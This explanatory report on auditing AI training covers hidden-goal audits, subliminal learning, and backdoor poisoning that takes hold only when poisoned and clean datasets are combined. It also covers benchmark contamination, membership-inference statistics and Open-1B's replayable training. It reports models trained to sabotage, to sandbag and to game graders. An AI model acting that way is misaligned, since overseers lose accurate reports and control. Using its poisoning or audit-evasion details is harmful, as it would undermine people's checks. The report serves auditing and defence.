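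Auditors can also report hidden goals that do not exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the prompt forbade the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that there was nothing to find. With two other prompts, it was right about half the time. Suspicions raised by testing therefore need to be confirmed, and the training data is an obvious place to check.

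None of these percentages measures how likely an audit is to find a real fault in a commercial model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, used ten models and one audit team, and warns that such games offer no quantitative guarantee. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviour are equally useful for finding behaviour that arises naturally.

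### Training data that looks harmless

An auditor could use a program to scan all the training data for poisoned examples that are easy to recognise, but this can miss traits passed on through subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in July 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love cats. They have it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and train a "student" model on the answers. When they then ask the student about animals, it sometimes prefers cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

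The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a likely mechanism, in which the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction and the student acquires a similar shift by learning to imitate the teacher's numbers. The student then has the trait even though no single line of the data expresses it.

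Filtering by content does not reliably prevent this. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the teacher paraphrased ordinary sentences, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The students' preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher made its student misaligned even after a filter removed 15 to 20% of the samples. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the finding to skills and backdoors.

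Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect but found that its strength depends on the trait, the task and the model, and that one model did not show it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also saw a trait pass on when they trained all the weights, though in most of these runs it disappeared as training continued.

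Provenance records can help when reading a dataset doesn't reveal a problem. If a record identifies the model that wrote the dataset, an auditor can test that model for bad traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* describes this safeguard as still promising. The record should include the exact checkpoint and its instructions, and show whether that checkpoint and the student model came from the same original model. This matters because developers often train on the output of earlier models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

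Even if an auditor tests a dataset by training a model on it, the dataset can still be harmful when combined with others. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

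The same thing happened in experiments that did not involve subliminal learning. In one, the poisoned examples were obsolete bird names, which can lead a model to write as if it lived in the 19th century. In another, the examples showed a model gaming its grader when prompted to do so. The researchers also tried a small image classifier with mislabelled digits, where the trigger was a white patch.

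| Planted behaviour | Trigger present, poisoned data only | Trigger present, clean data added | Trigger absent, clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | Low |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | At most 0.3% |

The explanation Clarke and colleagues propose is that the poisoned lists always combine the name Michael with the task of continuing numbers. Training could link German to either one, and it favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. That link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple statistical model, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

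*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for a close match. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give *L* ≈ 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives *L* ≈ 0.76. The group chose the constants to show the shape of the curve, so the closeness to 72% is not a test of the theory.

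Apart from the image classifier, these experiments used two small models and poisoned data that the researchers had designed. Unrelated clean data usually had a much weaker effect or none. Souly's backdoors worked regardless of how much clean data there was, so poison does not always behave this way. But an auditor who approves datasets one at a time could miss a backdoor that appears only when the developer mixes them, so the audit has to cover the mixture used in the training run.

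### Why testing still matters

Most unwanted behaviour is probably not planted, and training records may contain no sign of it. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had an AI agent hold hundreds of probing conversations with the model. Among other things, the agent found that the model tended to drift into spiritual language, which the company called a "spiritual bliss" state. Anthropic has since continued to test models for harmful actions in simulated workplaces. An inspector reading training logs would have had little reason to predict these results.

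Testing can also catch deliberate faults if the model does not hide them well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. Using an AI agent's reports and about 2,100 test conversations, a researcher identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, because few of the thousands of conversations contained evidence against the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores. The group had not trained the saboteurs to conceal their sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that tries to pass it.

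Tests of finished models may also improve. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to use the changes in a student model's weights to identify a trait it has picked up subliminally, without seeing the training data. An auditor could use this method when training records are missing, though the developer would have to share the weights.

The evidence that poisoning is a threat still comes largely from experiments. Researchers planted the backdoors and hidden objectives described here in models they controlled, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. For a hospital, ordinary mistakes in visit notes are probably a more pressing danger than a secret trigger phrase. Few cases are known outside experiments, but that is only weak evidence of safety, because a successful backdoor would be hard to notice.

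Product evidence therefore cannot replace process evidence where a hidden fault would do serious damage. But training records are of little use to an auditor who does not know what to look for, as when Claude Opus 4.5 inspected Anthropic's training environments without instructions to check for exposed reasoning. The two kinds of evidence work best together. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing by questioning the model until they knew which politician to ask about. A training record can provide that lead if it shows that one supplier's data repeatedly mentions the same politician. The record must include that supplier's data, however, and the most direct way to rule out undisclosed data is to replay the whole training run.

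## Llama 4 and benchmark scores: what outsiders can infer about training data

Developers seldom release the data and code that an outsider would need to repeat a training run. Outsiders can still study a model's benchmark scores, and sometimes the probabilities it assigns to a text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, critics accused the company of advertising the score of a model it had not released, and of training on test questions. Outsiders could prove the first accusation but could neither prove nor refute the second.

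### The Maverick on the leaderboard and the Maverick for download

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

On 5 April 2025, Meta introduced Llama 4 Maverick in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) and advertised a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of it, enough for second place on LMArena's leaderboard. Users had tried a different version and, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, were confused because it did not seem that good. LMArena said in a statement on 8 April (reproduced in Willison, 2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised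 the tested model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. It ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although the gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny.

The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta did not tell readers that the score came from a different version from the one they could download. LMArena could expose the difference because Meta had published the downloadable version's weights, so anyone could enter it on the same leaderboard.

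An anonymous online poster, quoted in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, alleged that company leaders had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training, and claimed to have offered to resign over it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality that users noticed to software that still needed fixing.

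In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to found his own company and may have had a grudge, but his remark fits what LMArena had already found. It is about which version Meta tested and doesn't show what Meta trained on. The public evidence on the training data is still an anonymous accusation and a denial from the executive responsible, and Meta holds the records that could settle the matter.

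### Picking the best of 27 variants

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unnamed Meta models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images. Google had ten unnamed models on the main leaderboard between January and March. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and enters its own models on Chatbot Arena.

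Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants, and their measured scores follow a bell curve around the true level with a standard deviation of σ. The best score will on average be 1.5σ above the true level for ten variants and 2σ above it for 27, so the developer's gain depends on σ. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they give a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which cannot both be right for the same σ. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that they chose the scatter arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

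Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference lies within the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from this error. A margin of 20 points implies a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would start out roughly 20 points too high.

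LMArena's better argument is that variants often differ, and that a benchmark should help developers find the best one. This benefits a buyer who wants what the voters like, if the developer sells the variant it picked, but Meta did not. A developer can also train a model to suit the voters' taste without using any test questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena notes that a language model, rather than human voters, judges the answers to ArenaHard's 500 questions.

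### When the answers are in the training data

A benchmark score is evidence that a model is fit for purpose because the test questions represent new questions it will be given. They no longer do so if the model was trained on the answers. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 100-question benchmark but recalled 30 of the answers from training. It solved 50 of the other 70 questions, or 71%, which is a better estimate of how it will perform on new tasks.

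Developers now concede that this happens. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The benchmark consists of 500 real bugs in open-source Python programs. The model receives a description of each bug and the original code, and its fix must pass tests that it cannot see.

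Many of these tests were unfair. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests look for a function whose name the description never mentions. A model that has memorized the original repair can supply the name, while one that works only from the description can write a correct repair and still fail. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its chain of thought included memorized information about which release of the software had introduced the required parameter. Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only six percentage points in the preceding six months.

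To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the original repairs and had it question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not given away the answer. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's identification number to do this. The results prove that the models were exposed to the tasks in training, but not that developers intended it, since the programs are public and developers train on public code. They also don't show how many points each model gained from the exposure.

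OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). This time the reason was that many tasks were faulty, about 30% by the estimate in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models looked up the solutions in the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A clean training corpus would not prevent this kind of cheating, because it happens during the test.

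Anthropic left one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, out of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination, according to a summary of the card by hugobowne (*Section 6*). For SWE-bench, Anthropic had Claude compare each of the new model's repairs with the original and score how likely it was to be memorised. Anthropic then discarded suspicious repairs at various thresholds, and the new model kept its lead at all of them. This gives a buyer some reassurance, but Anthropic chose and ran the method, and used one of its own models as the judge.

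### Testing whether a model knows the order of the questions

A model may have learned from a benchmark without being able to reproduce it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for such cases that relies on the order of the questions. A benchmark file usually lists its questions in a fixed order. If that file was in the training data, the model may assign question 2 a slightly higher probability after question 1 than after question 57.

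The tester joins all the questions into one text in the published order and asks the model for the probability of every token, given the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities measures how likely the model finds the whole text. The tester then shuffles the questions at random, computes the same sum, and repeats this for a total of *m* random orders. If *k* of them turn out likelier than the published order, then

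*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

If the published order ranks above all 99 random orders, *p* = 1/100 = 0.01. For a model that never saw the file, the published order is another random order, equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it would rank first by chance in about one test in 100. If four random orders rank higher, *p* is 0.05.

This reasoning requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that no order is more natural than another. A file that groups related questions together violates this condition, because a model will assign a higher probability to the grouped order whether or not it has seen the file. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of the files in MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions, had this defect. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to several open models with about seven billion parameters and flagged all but one as contaminated. That result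 doesn't prove contamination unless the flagged benchmarks had no natural order.

The simple version of the test also takes a lot of computation, because *p* can never fall below 1/(*m* + 1) and each extra order means running the whole benchmark through the model again. Oren and colleagues therefore cut the benchmark into, say, 50 blocks and shuffle the questions only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published version. If the model has never seen the file, these 50 differences should average about zero, and a standard *t*-test measures how far their average is from zero. For example, an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 5 gives *t* = 2/(5/√50) ≈ 2.8 and a *p* of about 0.003.

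To measure the test's sensitivity, the group trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text containing ten benchmarks, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test detected every benchmark with ten or more copies, most of them with a *p*-value too small for the computer to represent. It missed all three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

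Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on seven benchmarks, handling MMLU separately. Only one of the 28 results stood out, with a *p*-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. If there were no contamination, the chance of at least one result this extreme among the 28 would be about 3%. The group treats the Mistral result as borderline.

Anyone with enough hardware could run the test on the downloadable Maverick, but a negative result would not rule out that Meta trained it on benchmark questions. The test detects only whether a model was trained on the questions in their published order. It would miss questions mixed into post-training one at a time in random order, paraphrased questions, and textbooks from which the benchmark's makers took their questions.

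### Asking whether a model has seen one particular text

Membership inference is a way to test whether any given text, such as a novel or a patient's record, was in a model's training data. It usually relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it trained on. The tester measures how well the model predicts the text, perhaps focusing on the least predictable words, and classifies the text as training data if the score exceeds a threshold.

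Membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, often works little better than random guessing on the pretraining data of large models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model trained on a single pass through an enormous corpus may retain hardly any trace of a single document. Unseen texts can also share so many phrases with the corpus that they look much like texts in it.

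Some apparent successes at detecting training data were artefacts of the test datasets. Researchers who do not know what a model trained on often compare texts written before its cutoff date with later ones. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked six such datasets with a simple program that counted words, without consulting the language model, and found strong differences between the two groups of text in all six. A method may therefore seem to detect whether a model trained on a text when it has only detected the text's age.

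A tester can get stronger evidence by training reference models, some with the text and some without it, and seeing which group the suspect model resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that this kind of attack clearly beats guessing on pretrained language models, but few outsiders could pay to run it at the scale of a commercial model. A cheaper option is to pool weak evidence. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of many paragraphs and could then recognise documents and collections used in training, even when the individual paragraphs revealed very little.

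### A framework with controlled error rates

Pooling makes it harder to estimate how often the answer will be wrong, because paragraphs from one document are not independent evidence. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) proposes a procedure that limits errors for single documents, whole collections and lists of suspicious documents.

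The auditor splits each document into chunks, computes several membership scores for each chunk, and merges them into one using a formula fitted on documents whose status is known. The auditor then compares each chunk's merged score with those of chunks from documents the model never saw. This gives the chunk a value *pⱼ*, which is small if few unseen chunks score as high. The document's score is the average of cot(π*pⱼ*) over its chunks. Because this function is zero at *pⱼ* = 0.5 and very large near zero, a single passage can determine the document's score. If seven chunks have a value of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the document scores about 40, whereas a plain average of the eight values would be an unremarkable 0.44.

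The auditor then ranks the document among a second set of 99 unseen documents, just as the order test ranks the published order among random ones. If the document outscores all 99, its *p* is 0.01.

To test a collection, such as a publisher's journals, the auditor compares the scores of all its documents with those of the unseen set. The auditor measures whether scores differ more between the two groups than within them, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance produces as large a gap. This test can detect a difference for the whole collection even if no single document stands out.

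Identifying which documents were in the training data is harder. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents were in it, and that a test catches 16% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The test would flag 16 documents correctly and 99 wrongly. Niu and colleagues therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged documents that are flagged wrongly. They sort the *m* documents from lowest *p* to highest, find the largest rank *r* at which the *r*-th value is at most *rq*/*m*, where *q* is the chosen limit on the false discovery rate, and flag the first *r* documents. With 100 documents and *q* = 10%, a document flagged alone must have a *p* of 0.001 or less, but ten documents can be flagged together if each has a *p* of 0.01 or less.

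Niu and colleagues tried this on models whose training data they knew. The last two columns of the table are for collections in which half the documents had been in the training data. The tests of whole collections had a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the lists had a 10% limit on false discoveries.

| Documents and model | Stage | Members caught at 1% false alarms | Collections detected | Members named |
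|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, Pythia-6.9B | Pretraining | 15.6% | About 75–100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, Pythia-2.8B | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% | 96.7–100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% | 100% | About 75% |

The method is therefore much better at detecting that a model trained on a publisher's journals than at identifying which articles it trained on. Even when every scientific paper in a collection had been in the training data, the list included only 11 to 13% of them. The method did better on the medical records, which might matter to a hospital worried that a vendor has fine-tuned a model on its patients' data.

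The guarantees again depend on exchangeability, meaning that the unseen documents must be interchangeable with the suspect documents that the model did not train on. Otherwise, a document could stand out for reasons other than training. When Niu and colleagues filled the unseen medical set with unusually long answers, false discoveries exceeded the 10% limit in collections where the model had trained on few of the documents. They also prove that if the actual distribution of scores differs from an exchangeable one by at most δ, the limit on false discoveries rises from *q* to *q* + δ. With a δ of 0.2, a 10% limit would become 30%.

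For a commercial model, Niu and colleagues suggest using texts written after its release as the unseen set. These texts are certainly unseen, but they are also newer, and that difference misled earlier researchers. The makers of a new benchmark could avoid this problem by publishing a random half of their questions and keeping the other half secret. The secret half would be a fair comparison as long as nobody leaked it.

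### What closed models withhold

Both the order test and the November framework need the probability of each token in a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can compute these for a model with published weights. For a closed model, the developer decides whether its interface returns them, and a chat window that shows only finished answers does not provide them. Some of the scores Niu and colleagues used also need the probabilities of every other token the model could have chosen. To audit fine-tuning, the tester must also be able to query the original model.

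The framework also needs some documents already known to be in or out of the training data to fit its formula. Niu and colleagues note that a developer could supply this information, but the auditor would then depend on the company under audit. OpenAI's approach of prompting a model to reproduce a benchmark needs only ordinary text output. But it detects only what the model has memorised well enough to repeat, and a developer can train a model to refuse such requests.

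A positive result from a well-run test can therefore refute a developer's claim that it kept a benchmark out of training, but a negative result does little to confirm the claim. The model may have been trained on the questions only once, in another order, or in paraphrase, and the tester may have examined a different version from the one on sale. In the experiment with synthetic web text, the collection test detected 9 to 26% of cases in which only a tenth of a collection had been in the training data.

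The European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but these are too general to list individual test questions. An outsider who has the corpus itself can search it for those questions, but also needs a way to confirm that it is the corpus the developer used.

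## Open-1B, a training run that anyone can replay

An outsider could confirm that a developer used a given corpus by retraining the model on it and checking whether the weights match. This requires the data, the code and the settings, and few developers publish all three.

Users of a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, see only its output. The makers of open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, publish the final weights, but outsiders can only infer what data went into them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

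The developers of Pythia, OLMo, Marin and Apertus also publish their data and training code. LAION's *Open-sci-ref 0.01* describes the Pythia and OLMo pipelines as fully open, with intermediate checkpoints for studying how a model changes during training. For example, anyone can download the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from step 20,000 using the instructions in Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, according to *Swiss model Apertus discloses code, datasets*.

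Marin, an open lab within Open Athena, publishes its training runs while they are in progress. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, announced a model with 535 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens of training data, and linked to a public page with its architecture, data and predicted results. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the lab had committed in advance to a specific benchmark score. A developer who works this way would find it hard to drop a bad run quietly or change the record of it afterwards.

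With such a release, an outsider can rerun a filter or find the checkpoint at which an unwanted behaviour first appeared. But some releases are incomplete. When the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released its model Prelude 9B on 2 December 2026, it was still preparing the data from the final training phase for publication (GeekRadar, *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record*, 2026).

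Even a complete release does not prove that the published data produced the published weights. A developer could train on a clean corpus plus a few hundred poisoned documents, then publish only the clean corpus. Repeating the run would not normally expose this, because the new weights would differ from the published ones even if the developer had released all the training data.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

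Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a different total, even when the machine rounds correctly at every step. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

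Real chips keep more digits than this, but training involves sums with thousands of terms. A GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, splits a long sum among many parallel units and combines their results in a pattern that depends on the chip. An ordinary processor may add the same numbers one after another and get a slightly different total.

Chips also differ in how they calculate *a* × *b* + *c*. Some round the product before adding *c*, while others use a fused operation that rounds only at the end. For example, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088. If a chip keeps three digits, rounding this to 5.61 and then adding 0.0461 gives 5.66, whereas a fused operation gives 5.65.

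Results also differ because chips handle numbers very close to zero differently. Ordinary processors and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default, but Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. Each manufacturer also supplies its own random number generator, so the same seed (starting number) produces a different sequence from each generator.

These differences build up because each training step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that reruns of the same small experiment with the same seed differed by up to about 0.02 nats in the prediction error that training reduces. Such a difference hardly matters to a user, but an auditor cannot tell whether the weights differ because of rounding or an undisclosed training document. Methods that accept an approximate match, such as proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, can miss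 a small alteration.

Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, which gives the same result every time on the same machine. An auditor with different hardware needs bitwise reproducibility, meaning exactly the same numbers on any supported chip. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

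### How Open-1B makes every step repeatable

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model trained so that anyone could repeat any step exactly. The researchers work for Gensyn, which is building a marketplace for computing power. On every chip, their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order, never uses the fused operation, and replaces numbers very close to zero with zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides up the work.

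A replay also has to use the same text in the same order. Ordinary training software distributes text differently depending on the number of GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead define one continuous stream of text that depends only on the seed and the list of data files. The program uses the seed to choose which source supplies the next document and to shuffle the documents within each source. It then joins the documents and cuts the text into numbered windows of about 4,100 tokens. In the main phase, each training step uses the next 1,152 windows. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU handles each window, but the step still uses the same windows.

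The run used 48 GPUs in six machines. In each step, every GPU calculates how the weights should change to fit its own windows better, and the cluster averages the 48 results. Averaging requires another long sum, so the order of addition matters. Within each machine, the software adds the eight GPUs' results in a fixed sequence. It then combines the six machines' totals as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). Dividing by six could also give different results, because CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs divide in slightly different ways, so the software multiplies by a stored value of one sixth instead.

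After each step, the software computes a hash of the data, the proposed changes, the weights and the optimizer's state (the running averages that help determine the size of the next change). Gensyn publishes these hashes, along with a full checkpoint every 100 steps. The weights and optimizer state take up about 16 gigabytes, so saving them at every step would have required more than a petabyte of storage instead of about 13 terabytes.

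To check step 5,001, an auditor loads the checkpoint from step 5,000 and rebuilds the windows from the published corpus. A single device then does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adds the proposals in the cluster's order, updates the weights and computes the hash. If Gensyn had secretly added one extra document at this step, the hash would almost certainly not match. To check step 5,050, the auditor must also replay the 49 steps before it, because the last full checkpoint is from step 5,000.

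### What exact repetition cost

The run processed 400 billion tokens and took 29.5 days, including 1.7 days lost to failures and other engineering problems. On the same six machines, a standard program written in PyTorch, the most common training software, processed text 5.2 times as fast. That figure excludes the hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing included, PyTorch was 6.7 times as fast and would have finished in about four days.

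Open-1B reduced the slowdown by doing much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers. On one machine, a reproducible version with ordinary 16-bit numbers was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch, compared with 6.8 times for the 8-bit version. The lower precision may have affected the model's quality. After 400 billion tokens, its prediction error differed by about 0.2 nats from that of a 16-bit PyTorch model trained on the same text in the same order.

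Open-1B averages 25.4% on ten benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, averages 31.9%. OLMo trained on ten times as much text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues attribute their smaller training budget to limited resources and the slowdown.

### How much of the run someone has to check

At 4.72 million tokens per step, 400 billion tokens would take about 85,000 steps. The actual number is 80,957, mainly because the final tenth of the run used batches twice as large. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the formula for how likely random checks are to find a fault. If *k* of *N* steps are faulty and an auditor checks *s* steps chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty step is

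*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a single altered step, this is simply *s*/*N*, so 1,000 checks have a chance of 1,000/80,957, or about 1.2%.

| Altered steps | Chance that 1,000 random checks find one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | about 80,100 |
| 10 | 12% | about 29,900 |
| 100 | 71% | about 3,640 |
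| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 370 |

One altered step can matter, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to create a working backdoor would fill less than a tenth of one step of Open-1B. Putting them all in one step might work less well than scattering them, as Souly and colleagues did, but an auditor can't count on that. Checking the later steps would not reveal the change. As Xia and colleagues point out, those steps can be correct calculations from a corrupted starting point, and would therefore pass.

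Xia and colleagues tried to improve on random selection by checking more of the steps that showed unusual changes in prediction error or weights. In fine-tuning runs of 200 steps, the group of most suspicious steps included 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Compared with uniform random checks, the method cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but the audit took 38% longer when the suspicious group contained none of the skipped updates. A dishonest developer could also report smoothed figures to keep an altered step out of that group.

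Ruling out a single altered step therefore means replaying nearly the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing this work among many volunteers. Gensyn used H100 GPUs, which are data-centre chips. Judging by the speed of one of its machines, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and about 900 days for the run. The checkpoints divide the run into 810 stretches, most of which would take one H100 about a day. A gaming card would be slower. If each volunteer picked a stretch at random, covering all 810 would take about 5,900 attempts on average, so the volunteers would need a list of who has checked what.

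They would also need a way to deal with false reports. If somebody wrongly claims a mismatch, anyone else can refute it by repeating the step. But somebody who reports a match without running the replay will go unnoticed unless another volunteer checks the same stretch, so each stretch needs at least two auditors who do not work together.

Donaghy and colleagues report only completed checks that they did themselves. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which began from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the team compared the hashes of the repeated steps. This is useful evidence that the process repeats on Gensyn's own cluster. Donaghy and colleagues link to an audit app but don't report how many steps outsiders have replayed. "Fully auditable" means that outsiders can check the training claims, but it doesn't provide assurance that the claims are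 true until outsiders have covered the run.

### What a matching hash leaves open

If independent auditors replayed all 80,957 steps and every hash matched, they would establish that the published code and data produced these weights. Donaghy and colleagues also say that an auditor could be certain which biases the model may contain, which is true only in the sense that the auditor can search the data. The corpus contains 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filters that the collections' makers had applied. Any poisoned pages that passed those filters would be part of the declared data, and the replay would reproduce their effects exactly. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful but declared data from the scope of their own method.

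The replay does help once somebody finds a suspicious document. Because the order of the text is fixed, an investigator can work out which step used the document and compare the checkpoints before and after it. Open-1B also limits the tampering with random numbers that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because all of its random numbers follow from the seed 42 by published rules. A developer might try many seeds and keep a favourable one, but could not choose each number freely.

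Auditors also depend on Gensyn's software. Donaghy and colleagues list RepOps among what they provide, but call it a proprietary library in their conclusion. Gensyn warns in its documentation for a related product, which uses RepOps to run models rather than train them, that some components are proprietary and subject to its licence. If auditors can run the library but not read it, they could miss a fault that affects the original run and the replay in the same way, because the hashes would still match. The best remedy would be for another group to write its own version from the published rules and obtain the same hashes.

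Auditors will also have to preserve the exact version of the software. Gensyn changed the last digits of one operation's results in an update to the related product, so some records made with an older version may fail verification with the current one.

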